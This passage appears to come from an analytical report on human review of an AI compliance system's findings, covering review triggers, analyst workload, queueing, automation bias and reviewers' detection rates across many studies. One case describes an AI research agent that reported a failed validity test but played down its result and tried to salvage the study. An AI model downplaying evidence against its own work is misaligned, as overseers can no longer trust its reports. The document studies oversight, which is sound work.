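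The advantages of a cross-reference count are mostly practical. Anyone can open the source text, count the references and check whether the bank followed its rule, which is hard to do with a probe or a learned router. The count is available before the model runs, so the bank can assign an analyst as soon as an update arrives. It also doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so an obligation with four references is still reviewed when the model is confidently wrong about it.

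However, a cross-reference count is coarse. It gives a reference to a familiar definition as much weight as a reference to an exception, and it misses duties that the text only implies. Confidence scores and past corrections might catch those duties, so they would complement the count better than a second measure of the text's complexity would.

The count is also less independent of the AI than it looks if both rely on the same software. In ComplianceNLP, the software that resolves references also helps decide which provisions the language model reads. If it misses a reference, the model may lack a provision it needs and the count falls, so the finding can be both more likely to be wrong and less likely to reach a reviewer. A bank can reduce this risk by also counting references with separate software, such as a plain search for citations and phrases like "subject to", and sending a finding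 to review whenever the two counts differ.

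## The analyst time that review takes

Even if every review is worth its cost, a bank may not have enough analyst hours to do them all. The hours it needs depend on three quantities:

hours per month = findings per month × share sent to review × minutes per review ÷ 60

Suppose a system reports 300 gaps a month, the trigger selects 30% of them and each review takes 40 minutes. The bank then needs 60 hours of review a month. Two analysts who can each spare 40 hours can manage that, but not if the number of gaps doubles.

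Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, applies the same condition to patent offices, courts and scientific journals. When the work exceeds the available hours, either some items go unreviewed or reviewers check each one less thoroughly. The second happens with patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. Research that Naito cites found that promoted examiners searched less and granted more patents, and that the patents they granted were less valid.

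Hiring may only postpone the problem. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by 2.6 years. Naito is discussing fields where anyone can submit material and AI makes it easy to write more. Regulators don't produce rules at that pace, but a bank can double its load by widening what the AI monitors. ComplianceNLP covers about 48% of annual regulatory updates, and Guo and colleagues aim to cover the rest.

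### Why queues grow near capacity

A bank needs some spare hours beyond the average load, because findings arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average time an item waits before someone starts on it:

average wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × (1 + variability) ÷ 2 × average review time

Load is the hours needed divided by the hours available. Variability is 0 if all reviews take equally long and 1 if the standard deviation of review times equals their average. The table applies the formula to one analyst, with an average review time of 47 minutes and a variability of 1.

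| Load | Average wait, in working hours |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 |
| 80% | 3.1 |
| 90% | 7.1 |
| 95% | 14.9 |
| 99% | 77.6 |

Raising an analyst's load from 80% to 95% of capacity adds less than a fifth to the work but makes the wait almost five times as long. At 95%, the analyst has three spare minutes in each hour to work off a backlog, so the effects of one busy week last a long time. At 100%, the backlog keeps growing. Variation in review times also lengthens the wait. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, AI-assisted tasks have a variability of 1.25 and manual ones 0.10, and the higher variability would double the wait at the same load and average time.

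Whether the wait does harm depends on the deadline. Guo and colleagues note that banks usually have more than 30 days to adapt to a new rule, so a two-day delay hardly matters for most findings. But the institution in their trial had an internal 24-hour deadline for escalating the Critical liquidity gap, and at 95% load an average finding would miss it. The bank can review Critical findings first, but it also has to decide what happens to a finding that is still waiting. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, warns against letting actions go ahead whenever no reviewer is free, because the safeguard then stops working under heavy load.

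Congestion can also change which outputs reviewers check. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer checks an output only if its risk of error is above a threshold, and the threshold rises as the queue makes the reviewer's time more valuable. In one example with invented numbers, the threshold rises from 11% to 33% when riskier outputs become more common. In ComplianceNLP, an obligation with three or more references has a 15.4% chance of an ungrounded output, so a reviewer would check it at the 11% threshold but not at 33%. Reviewers in the model skip checks because other work is waiting, even if they aren't lazy and don't trust the machine too much.

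### Times and costs in the ComplianceNLP trial

In the user study by Guo and colleagues, an update took an average of 47 minutes by hand and 12 minutes with the system's help. The time per update in later use is less clear. Guo and colleagues write in one place that it settled at 15 minutes, and in another that it was 22 minutes in the first month of the trial and 12 in the fourth.

Some of the later improvement probably came from analysts checking less. They fully re-checked 78% of outputs in the first month and 23% in the fourth. If that change explains the whole drop from 22 to 12 minutes, a full re-check took about 26 minutes and an output accepted without one took about 8. A bank that wants thorough reviews should plan for closer to 26 minutes than 12.

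The monthly costs include projections for two later phases, in which people review less.

| Phase | Analysts | Infrastructure | Total | Change from manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual process | $45,000 | $0 | $45,000 | |
| Trial, all outputs reviewed | $37,000 | $11,200 | $48,200 | +7% |
| Less review of low-severity findings (projected) | $22,000 | $11,200 | $33,200 | −26% |
| Review of Critical and Major findings only (projected) | $9,000 | $11,200 | $20,200 | −55% |

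These costs don't fit the times, and Guo and colleagues don't reconcile them. Time per update fell by about two thirds, which should have cut the analysts' cost to around $14,000, but it fell only to $37,000. Guo and colleagues attribute the trial's high total to people still reviewing every output, but the 15 minutes per update should already include that review. Keeping the manual process going for comparison wouldn't explain the figure either, because it should have pushed the analysts' cost above $45,000.

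The projected savings come entirely from analysts' time. Guo and colleagues attribute them to lighter review of low-severity findings, but that can explain only a small part of the savings. At 15 minutes each, the trial's 2,460 or so updates a month take about 615 hours. Only about one update in eight led to a flagged gap, so the flagged gaps account for roughly 78 of those hours, and skipping all the Minor and Moderate ones would save about 55. To cut the analysts' cost from $37,000 to $9,000, the bank would also have to stop reading most outputs that report no gap, even if those take only five minutes each.

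The table also leaves out the work of setting up and maintaining the system. Connecting it to the institution's compliance platform took about three months of engineering, and maintaining the map of provisions takes another four to six hours a week. The $4.67 per document that Guo and colleagues report covers only infrastructure. With analysts included, the trial cost about $20 per document, compared with $19 for the manual process.

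### The load of each version of the rule

The system flagged 1,243 gaps, or about 311 a month. The table shows the estimated review time each version of the rule would need, first using the 47 minutes of the manual process and then the 15 minutes reported for later use.

| Findings sent to review | Findings per month | Hours at 47 minutes | Hours at 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged gaps | 311 | 243 | 78 |
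| Top two severity grades | 93 | 73 | 23 |
| All from Basel III documents | 75 | 59 | 19 |
| Three or more references, any grade | 34 | 27 | 9 |
| Top two grades with three or more references | 10 | 8 | 3 |

The estimates again assume that 11% of flagged gaps have three or more references, that 30% fall in the top two grades (the share among the 47 missed gaps), and that severity and reference count are independent. If every finding with three or more references were in the top two grades, the last row would rise from 8 hours to 27. Because the 30% comes from only 47 gaps, sampling error alone gives a range of about 45 to 107 hours for the top two grades' review time. Missed gaps may also differ in severity from flagged ones.

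The 47-minute figure is also uncertain, because it is the time taken to handle a whole update rather than to review one gap. A reviewer who starts with the relevant provision and policy clause should need less time, but updates that lead to gaps are probably harder than average.

The published rule takes little analyst time because it covers few findings. Each month, one analyst spends a working day reviewing 10 of the bank's 311 findings. If the month's 29 false alarms were spread evenly, about one would be among those 10. Any rule that selects 3% of findings would take equally little time, so the low burden is not evidence for using reference counts to choose them.

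The institution can also afford the wider versions. Reviewing all findings in the top two grades takes 65 hours a month more than the published rule, or about five and a half hours for each of the twelve analysts. Even the smallest projected budget, $9,000, may cover more than that. If $45,000 paid for 47 minutes on every update, an analyst hour cost about $23, so $9,000 would pay for about 385 hours, more than enough to read every flagged gap. That hourly cost looks low for compliance staff, but at three times the rate the budget would still cover the top two grades. The case for a narrower trigger gets stronger if the system expands to all regulatory updates, which would roughly double every figure in the table, or if the number of references in legal texts keeps growing.

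### What a shorter review misses

A bank can fit more findings into the same hours by shortening each review, but then reviewers are likely to catch fewer errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, measured this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs containing nine financial figures about three companies. Lijo planted one wrong figure in each defective brief. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and Lijo limited the number of lookups.

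| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught, out of 25 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 8 | 32% |
| 3 | 12 | 48% |
| 9 (every line) | 25 | 100% |

The first lookup helped most because the reviewer chose to check the incorrect figure about twice as often as it would have at random. With 25 drafts at each level, the difference between one lookup and three could be due to chance. But with a third of the lookups it needed for a full check, the reviewer missed about half the errors, and it caught none by reading the draft alone.

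Lijo points out that this was not a test of people. People get tired and interrupted, but they also know things about their own bank that no lookup would show. A compliance finding is also harder to check completely, because an analyst has no fixed list of nine lines that would settle whether it is right.

In another experiment the reviewer decided for itself how much to check, and 30% of the drafts contained an error. When Lijo gave it the true rate, it checked every line and no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Lijo counted three minutes for each lookup and ten hours for each error that got through, so the reviewer saved about 21 minutes per draft on lookups and lost 135 to errors. If analysts respond similarly, a bank that tells them only the system's average error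 rate will encourage them to check heavily referenced findings too little.

Lijo also argues that a claim of saved time means little without a count of the errors that got through. Dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task gives a break-even point, the correction time per error above which the tool no longer saves time overall. In the ComplianceNLP user study, the system saved 35 minutes per update, and 7 of the 96 conclusions changed with its use. In the worst case, all 7 were mistakes, which is 0.073 extra errors per update, and the system saved time overall only if an error took less than about eight hours to correct. If the manual conclusions were the wrong ones, the system was both faster and more accurate.

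### Review as a bottleneck in other fields

At least one company has already run short of time to review code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that set out to double its output with AI. Developers normally review each other's code changes before they are added. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of changes grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times, so the average number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

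The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the record doesn't show which. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval than other changes of similar size.

The company filled the gap with automated review, which rose from 19% to 84% of changes. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so quality didn't suddenly collapse, though He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. A compliance error could go unnoticed even longer, perhaps until a supervisor inspects the bank. Automated review may not reduce human reviewers' workload. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no link between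 using AI review and having less trouble keeping up.

A single AI screening run can create years of review work. Möller (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, used language models to help screen 56,198 web pages. The run produced 35,998 review records and sent 21,452 of them to a queue for people to assess. At 15 minutes per record, one full-time reviewer would need more than three years to clear the queue. Möller treats the queue as a measure of the review capacity needed, not as a count of confirmed errors. Stricter screening would shorten the queue, but some of the pages already set aside as low priority may also need review. When a model checked 300 of these pages, chosen for their higher risk, it raised concerns about 100.

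Banks have long had this problem in anti-money-laundering work, where software raises alerts and analysts investigate them. American firms filed a record 4.1 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, 8% more than the year before, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Those are only the cases that firms reported, and the number of alerts was probably much higher. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that over 95% of alerts are false.

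Estimates of the time each suspicious activity report takes differ by a factor of about ten. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* gives an average of 21.4 hours from a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, and 1.98 hours from FinCEN, the agency that collects the reports. Because the estimates differ so much, a bank has good reason to time its own analysts before it sets a trigger for review.

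Reducing false alarms may not reduce analysts' total work, because genuine findings need follow-up after the review. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a live system for finding money mules, people who pass stolen money through their accounts. The share of alerts that proved genuine rose from 61% under the old rules to 89% under the new system, but alerts also rose from 211 to 302 a month. False alarms fell from about 82 to 33 a month, while genuine cases rose from about 129 to 269. In the ComplianceNLP trial, analysts confirmed about 280 gaps a month, and the review times above don't include the work of changing a policy to close each one.

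## Whether reviewers catch the AI's errors

The cost estimates above assumed a detection rate, d, of 60%. An analyst who has doubts about a wrong finding but approves it anyway has not caught the error. If a share p of findings is wrong before review, the share still wrong afterwards is

errors left = p × (1 − d)

For obligations with three or more cross-references, 15.4% of ComplianceNLP's outputs were ungrounded. If reviewers caught 60% of these errors, 6.2% of the outputs would still be ungrounded, more than twice the 2.9% for obligations with no cross-references, which the published rule exempts from review. Reviewers would have to catch 81% of the errors to bring the rate down to 2.9%.

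The formula gives errors as a share of all findings. Since reviewers reject the errors they catch, errors make up a slightly larger share of the findings they accept, at p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d), or 6.8% in this example. The gap between the two figures is larger when the AI is wrong most of the time.

People planning AI-assisted work often have to guess d. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that the AI flags. Reviewing only flagged cases would bring 17 jurisdictions to the target for payment errors if reviewers corrected 60% of those errors, and 21 if they corrected all of them.

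### Why reviewers accept wrong findings

Automation bias can take two forms. Some reviewers skip the check because the machine is usually right. Others check, but they start from the machine's answer and look for reasons to agree with it. The second form is harder to notice because the reviewer has spent time on the finding and believes it is correct.

Survey researchers faced this problem long before language models. They often had one person assign a code to a respondent's answer and a second person, who could see that code, check it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, draw on that work to explain why people accept wrong suggestions. People rely on shortcuts to save effort, trust sources that seem competent, and assume that a suggestion has some logic behind it even when it is a plain mistake.

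AI errors may also be harder to spot than human ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human approval rewards a model for output that looks right to human judges, and that the remaining errors may not resemble the ones reviewers know from their colleagues. The paper makes this argument about AI-written research and does not measure the effect. But ComplianceNLP's most common grounding mistake, citing Article 25(1) where Article 25(2) applies, also looks right, since nothing in the wording is odd.

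Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students knew what share of each batch was cancerous. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. As the share rose, they missed a smaller percentage but raised more false alarms.

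This happens partly because a person who expects few positives needs more evidence before calling one, not only because attention lapses. If all mistakes are equally harmful, requiring more evidence is a sensible way to make fewer of them. It becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as with a Critical compliance finding. Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Epping and colleagues took the majority verdict of seven students on each image, and at 10% the groups appeared to miss more than individuals did. When each person is more likely than not to miss a target, a majority vote makes a miss even more likely.

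In the ComplianceNLP trial, analysts rejected 9.3% of flagged gaps, so errors may have been about as rare as the cancerous cells in the hardest batches. Results from students looking at cells are a poor guide to how many errors a compliance analyst would miss, but researchers have also found the effect in radiology and airport baggage screening.

### Checking an AI's figures in company reports

An experiment by Beck and colleagues, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, is close to compliance work because participants checked claims against a source document. Each of the 2,784 American crowdworkers saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and participants had to accept the figure or mark it as wrong. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand to control the errors. Only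 the last seven tables counted towards the results, and the figures for four of those were wrong.

Participants judged about two thirds of the figures correctly. Someone who marked every figure as wrong would have scored 57%. Their success depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Error in the AI's figure | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as a confused digit | 82% |
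| Real number from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| Number that broke the rules on what counts | 31% |

The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, but participants still missed most of the errors that required them to apply a rule rather than compare two numbers. Only 21% of participants accepted one correct figure that required knowledge of how companies account for purchased electricity. Compliance findings mostly need this kind of judgement. An analyst can quickly confirm that Article 25(2) exists and that the quotation matches, but has to interpret the rule to decide whether a policy clause satisfies it.

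Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. The extra work led them to make fewer corrections, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but that advantage disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for differences between participants. A review screen that requires a written reason for rejection but only a click for approval may have the same effect, which is bad for a bank if a missed error does more harm than a needless objection.

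A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI. These attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptical participants missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The study didn't assign attitudes at random, so the result doesn't show that making an analyst more sceptical would improve their work.

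Two other factors made no clear difference. One was a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants, which may have been too small or too hard to win. The other was whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong, as participants treated the later figures alike in both cases. Analysts may see months of mostly correct findings rather than three figures, so this result doesn't rule out that they become less careful over time.

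The participants had no training in emissions accounting, and the task was too short for fatigue to build up. No group worked without AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes came from automation bias and how many from the difficulty of the tables. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, which should have made errors easier to notice than they would be with a system that is right nine times out of ten.

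### Experts and planted errors

Reviewers with professional knowledge can still miss the AI's errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were right, so the fair mark was easy to work out. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, for which 5 was too harsh, and others saw work with only one, for which it was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

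| Error in the first mark | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh by 3 points | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient by 3 points | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label's effect on harsh marks was 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance under a colleague's label. Without this adjustment, the difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. The label had no significant effect on lenient marks, but that estimate was much less precise. Its confidence interval runs from a reduction of 0.63 points to an increase of 0.41, so the effect could be as large as the one for harsh marks.

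The label affected teachers' marking less than the original mark did. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points from the fair mark, and the average error in each of the four groups was between 46% and 64% of that. Much of the original error remained even when teachers thought a colleague had made it, although the answer was practically on the page. Some apparent trust in AI is therefore reluctance to overturn any earlier judgement.

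In compliance, a harsh mark would correspond to a reported gap that doesn't exist. If the pattern carried over, analysts would be more likely to confirm a false alarm when a machine raised it. But each teacher marked only one hypothetical exercise, with nothing at stake, and grading has its own norms about strictness. The experiment is better evidence that experts can leave an obvious error uncorrected than that compliance staff would favour strict findings.

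Two smaller pieces of evidence give direct detection rates. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors.

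These rates are all below the 60% assumed in the cost estimates. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones a system makes itself, so none of the figures applies directly to a bank. But a bank that plans for its analysts to catch 80% or 90% of errors, without measuring how many they catch, is assuming that they do about twice as well as the experts in these studies.

### When reviewers change the wrong outputs

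Reviewers may also overturn correct findings far more often than the 1% assumed in the cost estimates. If analysts rejected findings at the same rates as the experts in *EduPanel*, and 93 of 1,000 flagged gaps were false alarms, they would reject 41 of the false alarms and 91 real gaps. The department would record 132 overrides, and more than two thirds of them would be mistakes. The trial's analysts can't have objected that often, since they rejected only 9.3% of flagged gaps. Even so, the department would need to establish who was right before counting an override as a caught error.

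*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023) reports a failure of this sort in an experiment with professional radiologists. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The paper concludes that it is usually better to give a case to the radiologist or to the AI than to have the radiologist decide with the AI's help. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the fact-checking experiment described earlier.

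Sele and Chugunova, in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), found that participants were more likely to choose an algorithm when they could adjust its recommendations, but their changes made decisions less accurate overall. When participants had to hand a decision over completely, 66% preferred an algorithm to an equally accurate person. That share rose by seven percentage points when they could adjust the recommendation first. They were less likely to change a recommendation that was far off than one that was nearly right.

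A team can trust the AI too much in some cases and too little in others. An analyst may approve a long, fluent finding about an unfamiliar rule, then dispute a correct one about a policy they wrote themselves. A bank therefore needs to measure both how many wrong findings its reviewers accept and how many correct ones they reject.

### Studies in which review helped

The most favourable headline result comes from Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*. They had AI agents carry out social science studies, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. In one version, the agents worked without interruption. In the other, fixed computer code handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish. Three experts judged the results without knowing which version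 had produced each study. Critical failures occurred in 72 of 100 runs without these controls and in 16 of 100 with them.

That comparison combines the effects of human approval and fixed code. Zhu and colleagues used another 80 runs to separate them:

| | Failures without human approval | Failures with human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data work | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| AI-written code for data work | 14 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

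Across both rows, failures fell from 21 of 40 to 13 of 40, or by 38%. If approval worked only by stopping flawed studies, reviewers would have caught about 38% of them, well below the rate implied by the fall from 72 to 16. With 40 runs on each side, even the drop from 21 to 13 could be due to chance. But failures fell in both rows, and the fixed code seems to have contributed at least as much as the people did.

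The way Zhu and colleagues counted failures also favours human approval. They counted a run as a success if the person refused to publish a flawed study, because the flaw had gone no further. This rule is reasonable and suits compliance, where rejecting a false alarm stops it from changing a policy. But a reviewer who rejected every study would have a failure rate of zero, so readers also need to know how many sound studies reviewers rejected to interpret the rate.

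One of their cases shows what a good reviewer can add. The AI proposed to measure how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing insured rural residents with people in cities. A standard test showed that the two groups were already diverging before the scheme began, which ruled out the comparison. The AI's early drafts reported the test but played down the result and tried to repair the analysis. The person in charge had the authority to reject the study and did so, based on evidence that was already in the file.

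In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built for the Superior Court of Los Angeles, which reviews requests for judgment against debtors who haven't responded to a lawsuit. The tool checks each case file against legal requirements, such as proof of who has owned the debt, and highlights the passages that support each recommendation. In an experiment with 66 law students, those who used the tool were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement than those who worked alone. On requirements that took a long search through documents, the tool cut errors by up to 62%.

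This is close to what a compliance analyst does, and it shows that AI-assisted work can be faster without being less accurate. But the comparison doesn't measure how often the students caught the tool's errors. They may have done better with the tool because most of its recommendations were right, even if they rarely noticed the wrong ones. A bank can use a comparison like this one to find out whether analysts working with AI do better than analysts working manually. To decide which findings to review, it also needs to know how often its analysts correct the AI.

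People may also catch errors that machines miss, even if they catch few overall. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) tracked who caught which errors when a person and several AI agents ran X-ray experiments together. In three experiments, the person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. Those shares understate the person's ability, because other agents often caught an error first. The agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense.

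### Reading ComplianceNLP's override rate

The ComplianceNLP trial produced figures on analysts' behavior, but not the share of the AI's errors they caught. Guo and colleagues report that 34% of analysts accepted outputs without independently checking them in the first two weeks, compared with 12% by the third month. They credit the drop to a display of the model's confidence and weekly exercises in which analysts reviewed deliberately planted errors.

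It isn't clear whether these are percentages of analysts or of outputs. Of the twelve analysts who took part, 34% would be about four people, but 12% would be between one and two, so the percentages may refer to outputs. Either way, they measure how often people skipped the check, not how often a check found the error.

Over the four months, full re-checks fell from 78% of outputs to 23%. If the 12% also refers to outputs, about two thirds of outputs near the end of the trial received only a partial check, such as a look at the summary or at one cited article. The most important unknown in the trial is probably how many errors a partial check finds, because analysts handled most findings that way by then.

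Meanwhile, the override rate fell from 11.4% to 6.1%. This could be because the system made fewer errors or because reviewers caught fewer of them, since the override rate equals the error rate times the detection rate (p × d) when reviewers change only wrong outputs. The table assumes a detection rate of 80% in the first month and shows two combinations of p and d that give the same override rate in the fourth.

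| | Month 1 | Month 4, if the system improved | Month 4, if scrutiny declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs wrong before review | 14.3% | 7.6% | 14.3% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% | 43% |
| Override rate | 11.4% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Errors left after review | 2.9% | 1.5% | 8.2% |

In one case, the number of errors that get through falls by almost half, and in the other it nearly triples. A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell which case applies.

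Some evidence supports the more favorable reading. The team retrained the model during the trial, and estimated recall rose from 94.1% to 97.3%. That estimate is based on gaps that the manual process found and the system missed, so it depends less on how carefully analysts read the system's output. Overrides also fell less than full re-checks did, rising from about 15 per 100 re-checks in the first month to about 27 in the fourth. Guo and colleagues report that the later re-checks concentrated on severe findings and those that involved more than one body of regulation, so analysts may have become better at choosing what to re-check.

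Other evidence suggests less scrutiny. The team considered weekly reports comparing the system's accuracy with that of the manual process its most effective way of building trust. Such reports can make trust better informed, but analysts also learn from them every week that errors are rare. Under that condition, the students missed half of the cancerous cells and Lijo's AI reviewer almost stopped checking. Both things probably happened in the trial, and the published figures aren't enough to determine how much of the fall each one explains.

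### Precision depends on the same analysts

The rise in precision from 88.2% to 92.4% doesn't rule out that analysts became less careful, because the same analysts decided which gaps were real. A false alarm that an analyst accepts counts as a confirmed gap and raises precision. The share of flagged gaps that analysts rejected fell from 11.8% to 7.6%, closely following the override rate, as we would expect if the two figures largely measure the same decisions.

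Over the whole trial, analysts rejected 116 of 1,243 flagged gaps. If they never rejected a real gap, the true number of false alarms depends on their detection rate:

| Assumed detection rate | False alarms in total | False alarms accepted as real | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% (rule-based errors in the emissions tables) | 374 | 258 | 70% |
| 44% (experts in *EduPanel*) | 264 | 148 | 79% |
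| 60% (the cost estimates above) | 193 | 77 | 84% |
| 82% (misspelt numbers in the emissions tables) | 141 | 25 | 89% |

The published 90.7% is therefore the highest precision consistent with these figures, unless analysts also rejected some real gaps. If the true precision were lower, each finding would be more likely to contain an error. That would strengthen the case for review in one respect, but it would also mean that reviewers were catching a smaller share of the errors.

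The manual process running alongside could provide an independent check. If two teams find the same gap separately, it probably isn't a false alarm that someone approved without reading. Guo and colleagues report only 31 potential gaps that the manual process had not flagged, which implies that it had flagged the other 1,212. That overlap would strongly support the confirmed gaps, but it would also mean that both processes raised 109 of the 116 false alarms, since analysts rejected seven of the 31. So much agreement on false alarms would be surprising from a separate manual process, so either the two processes weren't independent or the 31 doesn't cover every difference between them.

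The seeded-error exercises could have answered the question more directly. The team knew which errors it had planted and presumably saw which ones analysts caught, and the fraction caught is d. Even a rough monthly figure would have shown whether overrides fell because of the system or the reviewers. Analysts who know they are in an exercise probably look harder than usual, so the figure would be an upper estimate of their performance in daily work.

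### Review in courts and a benefits agency

Experiments usually last an hour or less, and the reviewers are told to look for errors. In daily work, people review under pressure for years, and the results can be much worse. Before they tested their tool, Worledge and colleagues had law students audit 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had already granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed too late. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first.

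No AI was involved in those decisions, so automation bias can't explain the errors. The court's attorneys had an average of four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in files of about 55 pages. The student auditors, who applied detailed written guidelines, took about 14 minutes. The audit didn't include requests that the court had refused, so it measures the errors left after review rather than the detection rate. But it shows that a mandatory legal check by trained staff can leave serious errors in one case out of 25.

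Michigan offers a rare comparison between automated decisions and decisions that also involved people. From 2013 to 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify supposed benefit fraud. The agency later reviewed those decisions and found that about 85% of some 40,000 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44% of some 22,600 findings in which staff had played a part.

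Findings with human involvement were wrong far less often, but 44% of them were still wrong. Suppose that both groups of cases started with the same 85% error rate and that staff never dropped a real case of fraud. Staff would have had to catch about 86% of the errors to reach that figure. That detection rate is higher than any in the experiments above, yet almost half of the remaining accusations would still be false.

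The calculation is only an illustration, because nobody assigned the cases at random. Staff may have handled cases in which fraud was more likely from the start, and if so, they caught a smaller share of the errors than the calculation suggests. "Involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a single step in the process.

Lawyers provide the clearest example of people sometimes ignoring a duty to check. Under American federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers in New York nonetheless relied on six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge fined the lawyers responsible $5,000. Naito recounts another case in which neither the lawyer who filed invented citations nor the trial court caught them.

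These errors should have been among the easiest to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer can check a fabricated citation or a misquoted source against a legal database. The check takes a few minutes and needs no difficult judgement, but the lawyers didn't do it. Nobody knows how often this happens, because cases become public only when someone notices the error, and there is no record of the lawyers who checked and removed an invented citation. Similarly, a compliance department that records only that an analyst approved a finding can't tell whether the analyst opened the cited article.

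## Errors that a review of findings cannot reach

Even a perfect review of the gaps an AI reports cannot find the ones it missed. In the ComplianceNLP trial, such a review would have caught every false alarm among the 1,243 flagged gaps but none of the 47 gaps the system is known to have missed.

High precision can hide omissions. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched the files on a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. Although 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, they had found only 20% of the relevant documents in the collection.

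### Where a gap can disappear

A real gap can drop out at several points in the process:

| What goes wrong | What an analyst could still check |
|---|---|
| The system doesn't cover the new rule | Only the rule itself |
| The software doesn't extract the duty from the text | Only the source text |
| The system judges the policy compliant | A "compliant" result, if the system records one |
| An analyst rejects a gap that is real | The rejected finding |

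Losses at successive stages compound. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a keyword search, a software ranking and a human review that each keep 85% of the relevant documents that reach them. Together they keep 61% of the relevant documents. ComplianceNLP's estimated recall of 96% applies only to the three bodies of regulation it covers, which account for about half of a year's updates.

Guo and colleagues estimate that the live system misses about 0.7 obligations per 100-page document. They don't say how many of these the software never extracted and how many it extracted but wrongly marked "compliant". The difference matters for review because an obligation that the software never extracted has no result to review.

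Obligations that pass seem to leave a record in at least some cases. In the executive pay example, the bank's policy scored 0.78, well above both settings of the gap threshold, and the system still produced a report with reasons for its "compliant" verdict. A bank could send such reports for human review.

### The known misses and their causes

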